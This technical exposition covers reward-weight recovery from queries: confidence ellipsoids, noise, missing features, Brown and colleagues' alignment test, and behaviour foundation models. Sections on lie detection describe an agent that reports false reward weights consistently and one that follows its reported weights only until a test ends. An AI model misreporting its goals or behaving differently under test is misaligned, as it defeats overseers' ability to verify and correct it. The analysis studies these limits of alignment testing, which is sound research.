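This set is an ellipsoid. In a direction with singular value τ it extends β/√(τ² + λ) from the centre, so it is long in directions about which the answers give little information. For every weight vector in the set, the reward of a state s lies within β√(φ(s)ᵀV^(-1)φ(s)) of its estimate.

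They adapt the radius from a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2011):

β = √λ S + σ√(log(det V/λ^k) + 2 log(1/δ))

Here S is an upper bound on the length of w. If the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the ellipsoid after every query, so the number of queries need not be fixed in advance. The first term accounts for the bias of ridge regression, and the second for the noise.

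This radius depends heavily on λ. For the 48 queries in the coloured world, with δ = 0.05 and weights known to lie between −50 and 50 (so S = 86.6), setting λ = 1 gives an ellipsoid that extends 23 from the estimate for each colour, mostly because of the bias term. Setting λ = 0.0001 reduces this to 3.5. Ordinary intervals that assume a fixed number of queries and normal errors, with a 95% chance of covering all three weights, would extend only 1.2.

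The extra width makes the guarantee hold however the tester picks the questions and whenever the tester stops. A tester who computes an ordinary 95% interval after each answer and stops as soon as the result looks convincing will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A tester who fixes a plan of 48 queries in advance can use the shorter intervals.

### Noisy values

The Bellman inversion combines several answers, so their errors add up. If the answers for Q(s,a) and for V at each next state s′ have independent errors with variance σ², the recovered reward has variance

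σ²(1 + γ²Σp(s′)²),

where p(s′) is the probability of moving to s′.

At γ = 0.9, the factor is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for deterministic moves and 1.55 on the slippery ground, where the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With 100 equally likely next states, it is only 1.008, because the errors in the values largely average out. When there are many possible next states, computing a reward takes more queries, but the result is less noisy.

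Reaching the target of 0.5 with σ = 2 took 48 reward queries. The tester can reach the same target with 86 value queries: 36 for V(green) and 25 each for Q(white, toward green) and Q(blue, toward green). The white and blue reward estimates then each have a variance of 4 × (1/25 + 0.81/36) = 0.25. Both estimates depend on V(green), so it should get more queries than the others, and the errors in the two estimates are correlated. If the average answer for V(green) is 1 too high, both rewards come out 0.9 too low, but the difference between them is unaffected.

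Noise causes an additional bias when the tester has only Q and takes the maximum over actions to get V. The action with the highest noisy value tends to be one whose error is positive. If four actions have the same true value and the errors are normal with σ = 2, the maximum is 2.06 too high on average, so the recovered reward is 1.85 too low. Averaging each action's answers before taking the maximum reduces this bias. With 16 answers per action, the reward is only 0.46 too low. Repeating the whole calculation and averaging the recovered rewards doesn't remove the bias.

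So far, values and rewards had errors of the same size. If errors grow with the size of the answer, values become less useful for recovering the weights. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays on a white cell forever has a value of −100. An error of 1% in that value is as large as the reward of −1 that the tester is trying to find.

Value queries can also give more precise weights than reward queries if the tester knows the policy. At γ = 0.9, staying on white forever is worth ten times the white weight, so a value answer with an error of 2 gives that weight with an error of 0.2, while a reward answer with the same error gives an error of 2. Under other policies, value queries can be less precise. In the earlier example with two white cells and an agent that walks to green, they give the white weight a variance of 1.81σ² and the green weight 5.7σ², whereas one reward query per colour gives each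 weight a variance of σ².

Rupf and colleagues compare learning from the reward at every step of an episode with learning from only the discounted total. They prove that, if each number has the same noise, the variance from step rewards is at most (1 − γ^(2H))/(1 − γ²) times the variance from totals over H steps, up to the effect of the ridge penalty. For γ = 0.9 and long episodes, this limit is 5.3, so totals could be more informative by up to that factor. But if the noise enters at each step, the total accumulates the noise from every step, which increases its noise variance by exactly the same factor. Step rewards are then at least as good in every direction. A tester choosing between the two therefore needs to know whether the agent's errors arise once per answer or build up over the steps.

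## What must the tester and the agent share?

Asking more questions reduces the tester's random errors, but not errors caused by using the wrong features. Brown and colleagues assume that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features that it shares with the tester, and call this their biggest assumption. Recovering the weights from rewards or values requires a weaker assumption.

### The same span is enough

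Suppose the agent in the coloured world uses its own features: "dry land" (1 on green and white cells), "goal" (1 on green) and "water" (1 on blue). Its weights for these are (−1, 51, −50), so a green cell earns −1 + 51 = 50, a white one −1 and a blue one −50. A tester who uses the three colour features asks for one reward per colour and gets (50, −1, −50), as before, without knowing the agent's features.

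In general, let the agent's features be Aφ(s), where A is an invertible matrix, and let u be the agent's weights for them. Then

R(s) = u·Aφ(s) = (Aᵀu)·φ(s),

so the tester recovers w = Aᵀu. These weights give every state the right reward, but they describe the tester's features, not the agent's. The exception is a tester who asks for the weights directly, which is the simplest case in Brown and colleagues' theorem. This tester does need identical features. The agent would answer (−1, 51, −50), and anyone who read these numbers as the weights of green, white and blue would think that it prefers white cells to green ones.

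The tester's equations hold if the agent's list of rewards r equals Φw for some w, even if the agent computes those rewards with a large neural network. Equivalently, adding r to Φ as an extra column must not raise the rank. This must be true for the states the tester asks about and for those whose rewards the tester wants to predict. Identical features aren't enough if the agent combines them nonlinearly, like the animal that values water only when it is thirsty.

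The same condition applies to value queries that use the Bellman inversion, because the inversion gives R(s) before φ is used. The method for a known policy is more demanding, because each value it uses includes the rewards of all the states the agent will visit. A reward outside the span at any of those states distorts the weights.

### A missing feature

Now suppose the agent also likes to be near the shore, and a white cell that touches water earns 3 extra. A white cell inland then answers −1 and a white cell on the shore answers 2. The colour features are (0, 1, 0) for both, so no white weight fits the two answers. What the tester concludes depends on where the questions fall:

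| White cells the tester asks about | Estimated white weight | Error inland | Error on the shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inland | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| One on the shore | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One of each, with least squares | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

None of these estimates predicts the agent's route. Suppose the agent starts on an inland white cell and must cross one more white cell to reach green, either inland or on the shore. With γ = 0.9, the inland route is worth −1 − 0.9 + 40.5 = 38.6 and the shore route −1 + 1.8 + 40.5 = 41.3, so the agent walks along the shore. All three estimates give every white cell the same reward, so the tester expects the agent to be indifferent between the two routes.

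The bias has a general formula. Let g list the values of the missing feature at the states the tester asks about, and let v be its weight. With least squares, the estimate is on average

w + v G^(-1) Φ_sampleᵀ g.

The second term is v times the coefficients the tester would get by fitting the missing feature with the known ones. If a share p of the white cells in the sample lie on the shore, the tester estimates the white weight as −1 + 3p. That estimate is −1 after a thousand questions about inland cells and 2 after a thousand about shore cells.

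### What extra queries can reveal

Some set of weights always fits the answers to three queries, one per colour. But the tester can predict the answer to a fourth query, because its row lies in the span of the first three. If the tester has asked about an inland cell and then asks about a shore cell, the prediction is −1 and the answer is 2. With exact answers, one such mismatch proves that the agent's reward lies outside the span of the colour features.

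The extra query helps only if it is about a shore cell. If one white cell in ten is on the shore and the first question was about an inland cell, 22 more white cells picked at random include a shore cell with a probability of 90%, and 29 with a probability of 95%. To be certain that no cell is an exception, the tester would have to ask about every one, which features were meant to make unnecessary. Checking a second action at the same cell, which exposed a wrong discount factor, doesn't help here because every action at the shore cell leads to the same reward of 2.

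The tester can also detect misfit before it knows the weights. On a board with 64 colours, two white cells with different rewards are enough to reject the colour features, although finding the weights would take 64 queries. *On the Complexity of Representation Learning in Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) proves a related result for a learner that has to choose among several sets of features. A learner with the right features must explore every direction in feature space, but it may be able to discard wrong features without doing so.

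When answers are noisy, the tester has to distinguish misfit from noise. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between one inland answer and one shore answer has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a gap of 3 could easily be noise. With 16 answers about each cell, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.71, and the same gap is more than four standard deviations.

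No check is possible when rank(Φ) equals the number of states. For example, suppose a board has one green, one white and one blue cell, and the white cell is on the shore. The answers are 50, 2 and −50, and the weights (50, 2, −50) fit them. Any three answers would have weights that fit them, because three independent linear equations in three unknowns always have a solution. The tester gets every reward on this board right and will notice the mistake only on a board with inland cells.

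More generally, N states allow N − rank(Φ) independent checks. Adding features to avoid misfit raises the rank and leaves fewer checks. At the extreme, one feature per cell fits any agent, but the tester must then query every cell, because a query about one cell gives no information about the others.

### How far misfit can spread

Let ε be the largest error over all states under the best possible weights. On the board with the shore, ε is 1.5, because two white cells differ by 3 and any single number is off by at least 1.5 for one of them. The best weights are unknown, and an estimate from a few answers can have a larger error. For example, a tester who asks about one white cell can be wrong by 3 on another.

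As with a fixed error in the answers, the near-best plan of Lattimore and colleagues limits the damage. If the answers are exact, no predicted reward is off by more than

ε(1 + √(2r)),

where r is the rank. To see where this comes from, write the rewards as Φw + Δ, where no entry of Δ exceeds ε in size. Least squares treats Δ as if it were part of the reward. Its effect on the prediction for a state s is a weighted sum of the entries of Δ at the states in the plan. The absolute values of those weights add up to at most √d(s), where d(s) is the variance factor from the previous section, and the plan keeps d(s) below 2r. The extra ε is the misfit at s itself.

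This bound holds for every feature matrix, but some matrices allow much smaller errors than others. Lattimore and colleagues measure this with a factor λ, the most that any state's reward can change when the weights change in a way that alters each answer to the tester's questions by at most 1. With the best choice of q states, the tester can keep all errors to about ε(1 + 2λ). If λ is above 1, no method with q queries can guarantee less than ε(1 + λ).

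In the example with red and lava tiles, the possible error depends heavily on which tiles the tester asks about. Suppose the tester asks about a red tile without lava and a red tile that is one-tenth lava. Changing the weights by (1, −20) changes these answers by only 1 and −1, but changes the reward of a lava tile that isn't red by −20. So λ is 20, and a misfit of 0.5 can become an error of 0.5 × 21 = 10.5. If the tester instead asks about the red tile without lava and the lava tile that isn't red, λ is 1.1, and with the same misfit the prediction for the remaining tile is off by at most 1.05.

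A tester may hope to get rid of the factor √r by asking more questions. Lattimore and colleagues, who adapt an argument by Du and colleagues (2019), show that this can be hopeless. In a space with many dimensions, a huge number of vectors can be nearly perpendicular to one another. If these are the feature vectors, an agent that gives a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to all others has a nearly linear reward, whichever state it is. The tester can then find that state only by trying one after another. For some feature matrices, finding a state whose reward is within δ of the highest takes at least

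½ exp((r − 1)ε²/8δ²)

queries. With r = 1,000 and δ = 2ε, that is about 18 trillion. If the tester accepts a shortfall of about 91ε instead, fewer than 8,000 queries are enough.

These are worst cases over all states. If the tester draws states at random and cares only about the average squared error on new states drawn the same way, that error is of order r/n + ε² after n queries, and the misfit isn't multiplied by the rank. But a low average error doesn't help much if the agent plans its whole route around the one state where the prediction fails.

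### Three replies to the objection

Brown and colleagues reply to the objection about shared features by arguing that the features can be as complex as necessary, that robots can detect and learn missing features, and that a test can still be useful when the features match only roughly.

Complex features aren't enough, because the tester must know the right ones before asking the first question. The reply is stronger if the tester can look inside the agent and use the last hidden layer of its reward network as φ, but that tester could also read the final layer's weights directly and would need no queries. The tester's own reward would also have to lie in the span of these activations for the two rewards to be compared.

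Brown and colleagues cite a pilot study in a driving simulator as evidence that a rough match is good enough. They built an alignment test from real people's preferences between trajectories, and it classified agents correctly 72% of the time. When a program with a known reward function supplied the preferences, the best tests reached 100% accuracy, one of them with only six questions. Mismatched features or inconsistent human answers could explain the difference, and the pilot can't separate the two. It also used preferences rather than rewards, so it doesn't measure how far off recovered weights would be.

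Brown and colleagues add that a test based on actions or preferences only requires the *tester's* reward to be nearly linear. But an agent whose reward depends on something else can pass such a test and still not do what the tester wants. The two questions in their island test are whether the agent would rather finish on green than visit more white cells, and whether it prefers white cells to blue ones. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 11 on the shore, so that a white shore cell earns 10. If the white cells in the first question are inland, the agent gives the desired answer to both questions. But once it reaches the shore, it stays there forever, because staying is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, which is more than it can get by finishing on green.

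### Detecting what the features can't explain

The remaining reply rests on research in which a robot learns from a person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate two things at once from a demonstration: the weights θ and a confidence β. The robot assumes that a person chooses a trajectory with a probability proportional to

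exp(−β × cost),

where the cost is the weighted sum of the trajectory's features. With β = 0 the person acts at random, and with a large β almost perfectly. Doubling θ and halving β changes nothing, so they fix the length of θ. If the person cares about something outside the robot's features, the demonstration looks random under every θ, and β comes out low for all of them. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

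In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, confidence was low throughout.

The method did less well in two other cases. From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot had a feature for, but they lowered it gradually instead of at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor match. The method can therefore fail to detect that a feature is missing, or doubt one that is present.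 Bobu and colleagues consider it a more basic limit that a robot can mistake a poor fit for slight noise, especially when it has many features to explain the input with.

A tester who can ask for rewards can handle noise more easily, because repeated answers about one state show how large the noise is. Correlation is as harmful as before. If every white cell on the test board lies on the shore, the white weight of 2 will fit any number of answers. This resembles the dependent features discussed earlier, except that the tester can't detect the problem by computing a rank, because there is no column for the shore.

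### Adding the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), once the robot detects that a feature is missing, the person teaches it the feature with *feature traces*. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away, so that the feature falls steadily from about 1 to about 0. Each pair of states along the trace gives a comparison, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the paper's reward experiments, gives 741. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to φ with a weight of 0, then uses the person's original correction to set the weight.

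In robot arm tasks with one unknown feature each, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network trained on full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. In a simulated version, 12 users with technical backgrounds taught features that were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. But the experimenters told them which features to teach, so it is still unclear whether people can teach a feature they have noticed only vaguely, such as comfort.

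*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes the method more fully and extends it to rewards learned offline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that traces are purely supplementary, because a trace adds a feature (a column of Φ, in the tester's terms) but another kind of feedback has to determine its weight.

In all this work, the person knows what is missing and teaches it to the robot. The tester has the opposite problem, lacking a feature that the agent has. Reward queries offer another way to find it. After fitting the inland cells, the tester sees that the rewards on some white cells are 3 higher than the fit predicts, while those on others match it, and can look for a property that separates the two groups. Adding a "touches water" column raises the rank to 4, and the answers already collected then give the weights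 (50, −1, −50, 3).

The tester has to think of the right property. If a list of 20 yes-or-no candidates includes it, five queries can be enough to find it, provided each query is on a white cell where half of the remaining candidates equal 1. If the list doesn't include it, the tester may end up with no candidate, or with a wrong one that happens to fit.

More recently, researchers have mostly tried to give robots human features from the start. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had 25 people customise a small robot by browsing videos, sounds and head movements. A network learned features that place two behaviours a user tried out closer to each other than to one the user ignored. When 42 other people ranked behaviours, these features captured their preferences better, and in fewer dimensions, than features learned without human input.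 *CIVIL* (2025) has people mark relevant objects and explain their demonstrations in words, so that the robot can ignore irrelevant parts of what it sees.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study features that are present but that people neglect while demonstrating. If the distance from a laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been busy keeping a cup upright. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which the feature did or didn't matter, tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. This recovered better weights than asking random questions did. The method starts from a given list of features and can't discover any others. A reward query avoids the ambiguity between neglect and indifference, because a feature with zero weight doesn't change any answer.

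*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses one network to turn situations into features for all users. This network is then frozen, and each group of users gets its own function from features to rewards. This resembles the tester's model, with one φ and several sets of weights, although the functions needn't be linear. It also has the same weakness, since whatever the common network leaves out is missing for everyone.

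So the reply about learning missing features is most convincing for an agent trained to use the tester's features. The tester can't assume that training in a "driver's test" that should work on any agent, including one from an unknown maker.

### Can the agent report its reward?

Brown and colleagues define a rational agent as one that takes only actions with the highest Q-value under some reward function. They add that such an agent can answer any question about its policy or values. The answers exist mathematically, but the agent may have no way to produce them. For example, a robot that learned to copy a driver has a policy but may have no reward function. Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so rationality doesn't determine which one the agent should report. If the agent picks one and answers according to it, the tester recovers the one it picked.

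### Can the tester detect a lie?

Suppose the agent's real weights are (50, −1, 1000), so it heads for the water. If it answers every question as if they were (50, −1, −50), the tester recovers those false weights. The answers to extra reward queries match the tester's predictions, since each is φ(s)·w for the same false w. The agent can also answer value queries with 50, 44 and −5, as an honest agent with those weights would. It also passes the checks for a wrong discount factor and wrong transition probabilities.

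No other set of questions would do better, because the agent answers exactly as an honest agent with weights (50, −1, −50) would. Any procedure that uses only the answers must reach the same verdict on both agents. Rank, residuals and confidence ellipsoids measure whether the answers are consistent with each other, and false answers can be fully consistent. The tester can detect a lie only if it makes the answers inconsistent. For example, if the agent misreports a single white cell, asking about that cell and another white one reveals the contradiction. Even then, the tester can't tell from the answers alone whether the agent lied or has a feature for that cell that the tester lacks.

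### Does the agent act on what it reports?

To catch a consistent lie, the tester needs evidence other than answers, most obviously the agent's behaviour. The tester can compute the best policy for the reported weights and check whether the agent follows it. The agent with a weight of 1000 for blue fails this test when it walks into the water.

A smaller lie is harder to catch. Suppose the real weight of blue is −2 and the agent reports −50. On a board where the shortest way to green avoids blue, the agent acts as it would if its report were true. Now put one blue cell between the agent's white cell and green, with a detour over three white cells. At γ = 0.9, crossing blue is worth −1 − 1.8 + 40.5 = 37.7 to the agent and the detour only 29.4, so it crosses. Under the reported weights, crossing would be worth −5.5, and the detour would be better. The tester therefore has to choose boards on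 which the reported weights and the dangerous alternatives lead to different actions. Even then, an agent that recognises the test can follow the reported weights until the test ends.

An honest agent can also fail to act on its reward. Suppose it reports (50, −1, −50) correctly but looks only one step ahead. When all its neighbours are white, every move looks equally good, and it may wander for a long time before it finds green. A tester who recovered the correct weights would wrongly predict that it will walk straight to green. Value queries can reveal this if the agent reports the values of the policy it actually follows. The Bellman inversion still gives the correct rewards, but the reported values are lower than the best values those rewards allow.

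Brown and colleagues suggest a looser test for agents with limited rationality or slightly wrong features. It drops preference questions whose two trajectories differ in estimated value by less than some margin, so small mistakes don't count as misalignment. The margin doesn't help against an agent that answers from one set of weights and acts on another, because that agent can answer the remaining questions perfectly.

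## How well does recovery work with learned features?

A tester who doesn't know the right features can first learn them from data, then solve for the weights. Researchers have tried this to tell a robot controller which task to perform and to fit a language model to one person's taste. In the robot case the answers are rewards, so we can compare the number of answers with the rank of Φ, whereas in the language model case people only choose between two responses.

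### Controllers trained for every reward in the span

A *behaviour foundation model* is a controller that learns how to act from recorded movements without rewards, before anyone gives it a task. It learns features φ(s) and, for every weight vector z, a policy π_z that should be optimal for the reward z·φ(s), along with that policy's successor features ψ(s,z).

Rupf and colleagues used the forward-backward method, which learns the features φ and the successor features from one prediction problem. A network predicts how often policy π_z will visit one state after starting from another, discounting later visits, and expresses this as the dot product of two vectors. The vector for the visited state, after rescaling, gives φ, and the vector for the starting state gives the successor features. Their model had 50 features and was trained on 10 million recorded steps.

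To specify a new task, someone labels a sample of states with rewards, and a program regresses these rewards on the features. The resulting weights determine which policy is used, with no further training. Like the tester, the controller knows φ but not the weights, and whoever defines the task answers the reward queries. The selected policy is optimal if the reward lies in the span of the features and the networks have learned everything exactly.

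The standard procedure uses 50,000 labelled states. In a simulation, a program can generate the labels with little computation. For a robot that relies on camera images, judging success from a single image may be difficult or expensive.

### Finding the weights while acting

Rupf and colleagues let the controller collect its own labels with a method they call OpTI-BFM. It keeps the ridge estimate ŵ and the confidence ellipsoid described earlier. At every step, it looks for the policy that would earn the most if the true weights were the most favourable ones in the ellipsoid. This means choosing z to maximise

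ψ(s,z)·ŵ + β√(ψ(s,z)ᵀV^(-1)ψ(s,z)).

The first term is the estimated return of policy π_z, and the second measures how uncertain that estimate is. The controller takes one action from the selected policy, observes a reward, updates ŵ and V, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose one policy leads to green, another to blue and a third to purple. Based on the labels so far, the return from green is between 45 and 55, from blue between −60 and 60, and from purple between −10 and 10. The controller tries blue first because it has the highest upper limit. If blue turns out to be worth about −50, the controller goes to green from then on. It never visits purple, which can't be better than green, so the weight of purple stays uncertain. The method needs fewer labels partly because it leaves such weights uncertain, whereas a tester who wants all the weights would have to ask about purple too.

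The controller can't search every possible z, so it tries 128 random candidates from an ellipsoid with twice the radius. Each step then takes 3.6 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.8 for running a policy alone. A simpler variant avoids the search by drawing one z from a normal distribution around ŵ, but it did clearly worse on one of the three simulated bodies tested.

### The regret bound

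*Regret* is the total return the controller loses over n episodes compared with one given the weights from the start. Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected regret grows at most like d√n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore shrinks like d/√n, so a controller with twice as many features needs about four times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

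The proof starts with the case where the true weights lie in the ellipsoid. The chosen policy's upper limit is then at least the best policy's true return, so the loss in an episode is at most the gap between that limit and the chosen policy's true return. This gap is at most 2β times the square root in the formula above. Large gaps can't persist, because following a policy whose return is uncertain produces labels that shrink the ellipsoid in the relevant direction. Over n episodes, the squares of these square roots add up to about d log n, so the square roots themselves add up to at most about √(nd log n). The radius β contributes another factor of about √(d log n).

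One step in this argument needs extra work. The ellipsoid comes from the features of single states, while the gap depends on successor features, which add up features over an episode. To connect the two, Rupf and colleagues use their comparison of step rewards with discounted totals, which came up in the discussion of noise. It rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives, for any direction x in the space of weights,

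(Σ γ^t x·φ_t)² ≤ (Σ γ^(2t)) × Σ (x·φ_t)².

The left side is the information about direction x from the total, and the last sum is the information from the separate rewards. Regressing on rewards is therefore at least as efficient as regressing on totals, up to a factor of Σγ^(2t), which is about 25 for a long episode with the model's discount factor of 0.98.

The factor can matter. Suppose an agent stays in one state for 1,000 steps, and one noisy reward provides 1 unit of information. Separate rewards provide 1,000 units, while a total with the same amount of noise as one reward provides 2,500. If noise enters at every step instead, the total provides only 99. Separate rewards can also give more independent equations per episode. A total gives only one, so finding 50 weights takes at least 50 episodes, while a single episode of separate rewards can give all 50 equations.

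The regret bound covers a version of OpTI-BFM that changes z only between episodes. It assumes exact successor features, a perfect search for z, known limits on the size of the weights and features, and a reward in the span of the features apart from random noise. In the experiments, Rupf and colleagues also replaced the theorem's formula for β with a fixed value, so the guarantee doesn't cover these runs. They tried three values and reported the one with the highest total return for each simulated body, though they found that the method was not sensitive to the choice.

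### How the number of labels compares with the rank

The main experiments used a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, each with four tasks. OpTI-BFM matched the standard procedure on all 12 tasks within five episodes (5,000 steps, with one label per step).

| Source of the rewards | Labels | Labels per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers at 50 states with independent rows | 50 | 1 |
| OpTI-BFM, one label per step | 5,000 | 100 |
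| Standard regression on recorded states | 50,000 | 1,000 |

The first row follows from the rank theorem if the 50 features are linearly independent and the reward lies in their span. The other two rows aren't minimum requirements. Rupf and colleagues used 50,000 labels because that is standard practice. When they fitted weights to smaller samples from other sources, data from a general exploration method did better than data from randomly chosen policies, and OpTI-BFM's data tended to be somewhat better still. Some of the drop from 50,000 to 5,000 comes from simply using fewer labels, so it doesn't measure the benefit of choosing states well.

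Recovery probably needs more than one label per feature because consecutive states in a walk are similar, so many of the equations nearly repeat earlier ones. The rewards also don't lie exactly in the span of the learned features, so different sets of 50 states would give different weights. And the experiments measured when the controller performed well, which may happen before or after the weights become accurate.

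In another variant, the controller decides at each state whether to ask for a label. It asks only if

log(1 + φ(s)ᵀV^(-1)φ(s)) ≥ κ,

where κ is a threshold. The left side is the increase in the logarithm of the determinant of V, the quantity that a D-optimal plan maximises. It doesn't depend on the answer, so the controller can compute it before asking. On the coloured board with a ridge penalty of 1, the first label for a white cell is worth log 2 = 0.69 and the tenth only log 1.1 = 0.095. With κ = 0.1, the controller would ask for nine labels per colour and then stop.

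This variant needed about a tenth as many labels for similar performance, especially on easier tasks. A tenth of 5,000 would be 500 labels, or 10 per feature. A higher threshold reduces the number of labels but requires more episodes, because the controller has to wait until it reaches an informative state. A tester who can ask about any state without travelling there doesn't face this trade-off.

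Rupf and colleagues also tested a changing task by gradually raising or lowering the walker's target speed after it had learned the first one. The controller adapted poorly when all labels counted equally, but it followed the target better when older labels counted less. If older labels lost weight too quickly, the estimate stayed uncertain and the controller could settle on poor behaviour.

If the reward can differ from a linear function of the features by up to ζ, the regret bound gains a term that grows like ζnd, so the average loss per episode need not approach zero. Errors in the successor features add a term that grows like n√(dn). The loss in one episode is limited, so the true regret can't grow faster than n, and this term makes the bound useless over many episodes. In the experiments, however, performance fell to that of random policies only when Rupf and colleagues added errors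 with a length of about 1,000, while the successor features have a length of at most about 350.

### When the best-fitting weights give a poor policy

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that least squares often optimizes the wrong objective when the reward lies outside the span of the features. More labels don't fix this, because least squares treats every sampled state alike, while a good policy may depend on a few states with high rewards.

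Suppose a board has 150 white cells and one green cell, and the task never ends. White cells earn −1 and green earns 50 at every step. The only feature is brightness, which is 1 for white and 2 for green. No weight fits both rewards, and least squares gives

w = (150 × (−1) + 2 × 50)/(150 × 1² + 2²) = −50/154 = −0.32.

The predicted rewards are −0.32 for white and −0.65 for green, so the controller stays on white. With any positive weight, it would have gone to green, where it should be. A weight of 0.1, for example, gives the optimal policy and raises the sum of squared errors by only 1%, from 2,634 to 2,662.

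Tu and colleagues prove a bound on the return lost by following the policy that is optimal for predicted rewards r̂ instead of true rewards r:

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖r̂ − r‖_∞

The first factor is the sum of the differences between the two policies' discounted visits to each state, taken for the worst starting state. The second is the largest error in any predicted reward. The proof relies on the chosen policy being at least as good as any other under the predicted rewards. Any loss under the true rewards must therefore come from prediction errors at states where the two policies' discounted visits differ.

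When γ = 0.9 and the agent starts on the white cell beside green, the optimal policy makes one visit to white and 9 discounted visits to green. The chosen policy makes 10 discounted visits to white. The differences in visits add up to 18 and the largest reward error is 50.6, so the bound on the loss is 912. The actual loss is 459. With the weight of 0.1, the largest reward error is still 49.8, but the chosen policy makes the same visits as the optimal policy, so the loss is zero.

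Least squares ignores the visits. It minimises the average squared error rather than the largest error, so it doesn't minimise the second factor either. On this board, the white cells mostly determine the average.

A method that minimised the difference in visits directly would have to know the optimal policy already. Tu and colleagues instead rely on two observations, which they describe as empirical rather than guaranteed: optimal policies spend more time in high-reward states, and rewards with a similar ranking tend to produce similar visits. Their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), splits the labelled states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N. Starting from the least-squares weights, it takes 500 gradient steps to reduce

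log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ × (average squared change in the predicted rewards).

The lowest predictions in G contribute most to the first sum, so reducing that sum mainly raises them. Reducing the second sum mainly lowers the highest predictions in N. The last term penalizes changes from the least-squares predictions. The calculation takes about a second and needs no labels beyond those used for least squares.

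### Gains and losses by task

The largest improvements came on tasks with sparse rewards, where only reaching a goal is rewarded. Tu and colleagues tested nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks with five methods of learning features. The average success rate across all of them rose from 28.7% with least squares to 35.1% with BLS. Two methods that adjusted the weights by acting in the environment, with 20 labelled episodes per task, reached 20.8% and 27.7%. The comparison didn't include OpTI-BFM.

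BLS did better than least squares in 37 of the 45 combinations of task group and feature method, and worse in 8. Some gains were large. With one set of features, success at moving a single cube rose from 20.3% to 55.9%, and with another, success with two cubes rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. But with forward-backward features, success in one large maze fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. When the controller saw images instead of exact positions, the average gains were mostly smaller, and with one set of features average success barely rose, from 23.2% to 23.3%.

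On 20 tasks with dense rewards, which give some feedback in most states, the average return rose from 563 to 619. Tu and colleagues report that the return averaged over four feature methods improved on 18 of these tasks. But it fell in 23 of the 80 individual combinations of task and feature method, mostly by a little. With forward-backward features, the return fell on half of the tasks, although large gains on a few others raised the average.

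Rupf and colleagues used forward-backward features. With those features, on the same three kinds of body, BLS raised the average return by only about 1%. Least squares was already a reasonable choice for this kind of task, and the critique doesn't undermine Rupf and colleagues' result.

On 45 movement tasks for a simulated humanoid, BLS raised the average score across five trained models from 0.496 to 0.648, where 1 is an expert's score. An older method that gives high-reward states much more weight reached 0.613 on its own. Changing the weighting alone therefore achieved most of the gain, which supports the explanation that least squares gives too much weight to ordinary states. Starting BLS from the older method's reward weights raised the score to 0.700.

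Adding features might seem to be the obvious remedy, because a larger span can contain more rewards. Tu and colleagues trained models with between 25 and 1,000 features on one maze and inferred the weights from the same number of reward samples each time:

| Number of features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
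| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

The standard sample in these experiments was 10,000 states, or 20 per feature for the model with 500 features. A shortage of equations therefore doesn't explain that model's 9.2% success rate, and neither does a lack of good policies, since BLS found weights for the same model that succeeded 79.6% of the time. But the results for the largest models are uncertain, because there were only three training runs and the standard deviation for BLS with 1,000 features was 16.7 percentage points.

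BLS improves a controller's behaviour by distorting the predicted rewards. It then scales the weights to length 1, which discards the size of the rewards. A tester who wants to predict an agent's rewards should therefore prefer the least-squares weights. BLS cannot improve behaviour if the reward lies exactly in the span of the features and the policies are well trained, because the least-squares weights already give the optimal policy.

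### Reward weights for one person

People who help train language models usually say which of two responses they prefer, and the standard method combines everyone's choices into one reward model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, such a model leaves nearly half of them dissatisfied.

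Each person h has their own weights w_h, but everyone shares the same features, so the reward of response y to prompt x is w_h·φ(x,y). A language model with 2 billion parameters computes the features. Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together to make the observed choices as likely as possible under the logistic model. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights have to be learned. This is a logistic regression, so any local optimum is also a global one.

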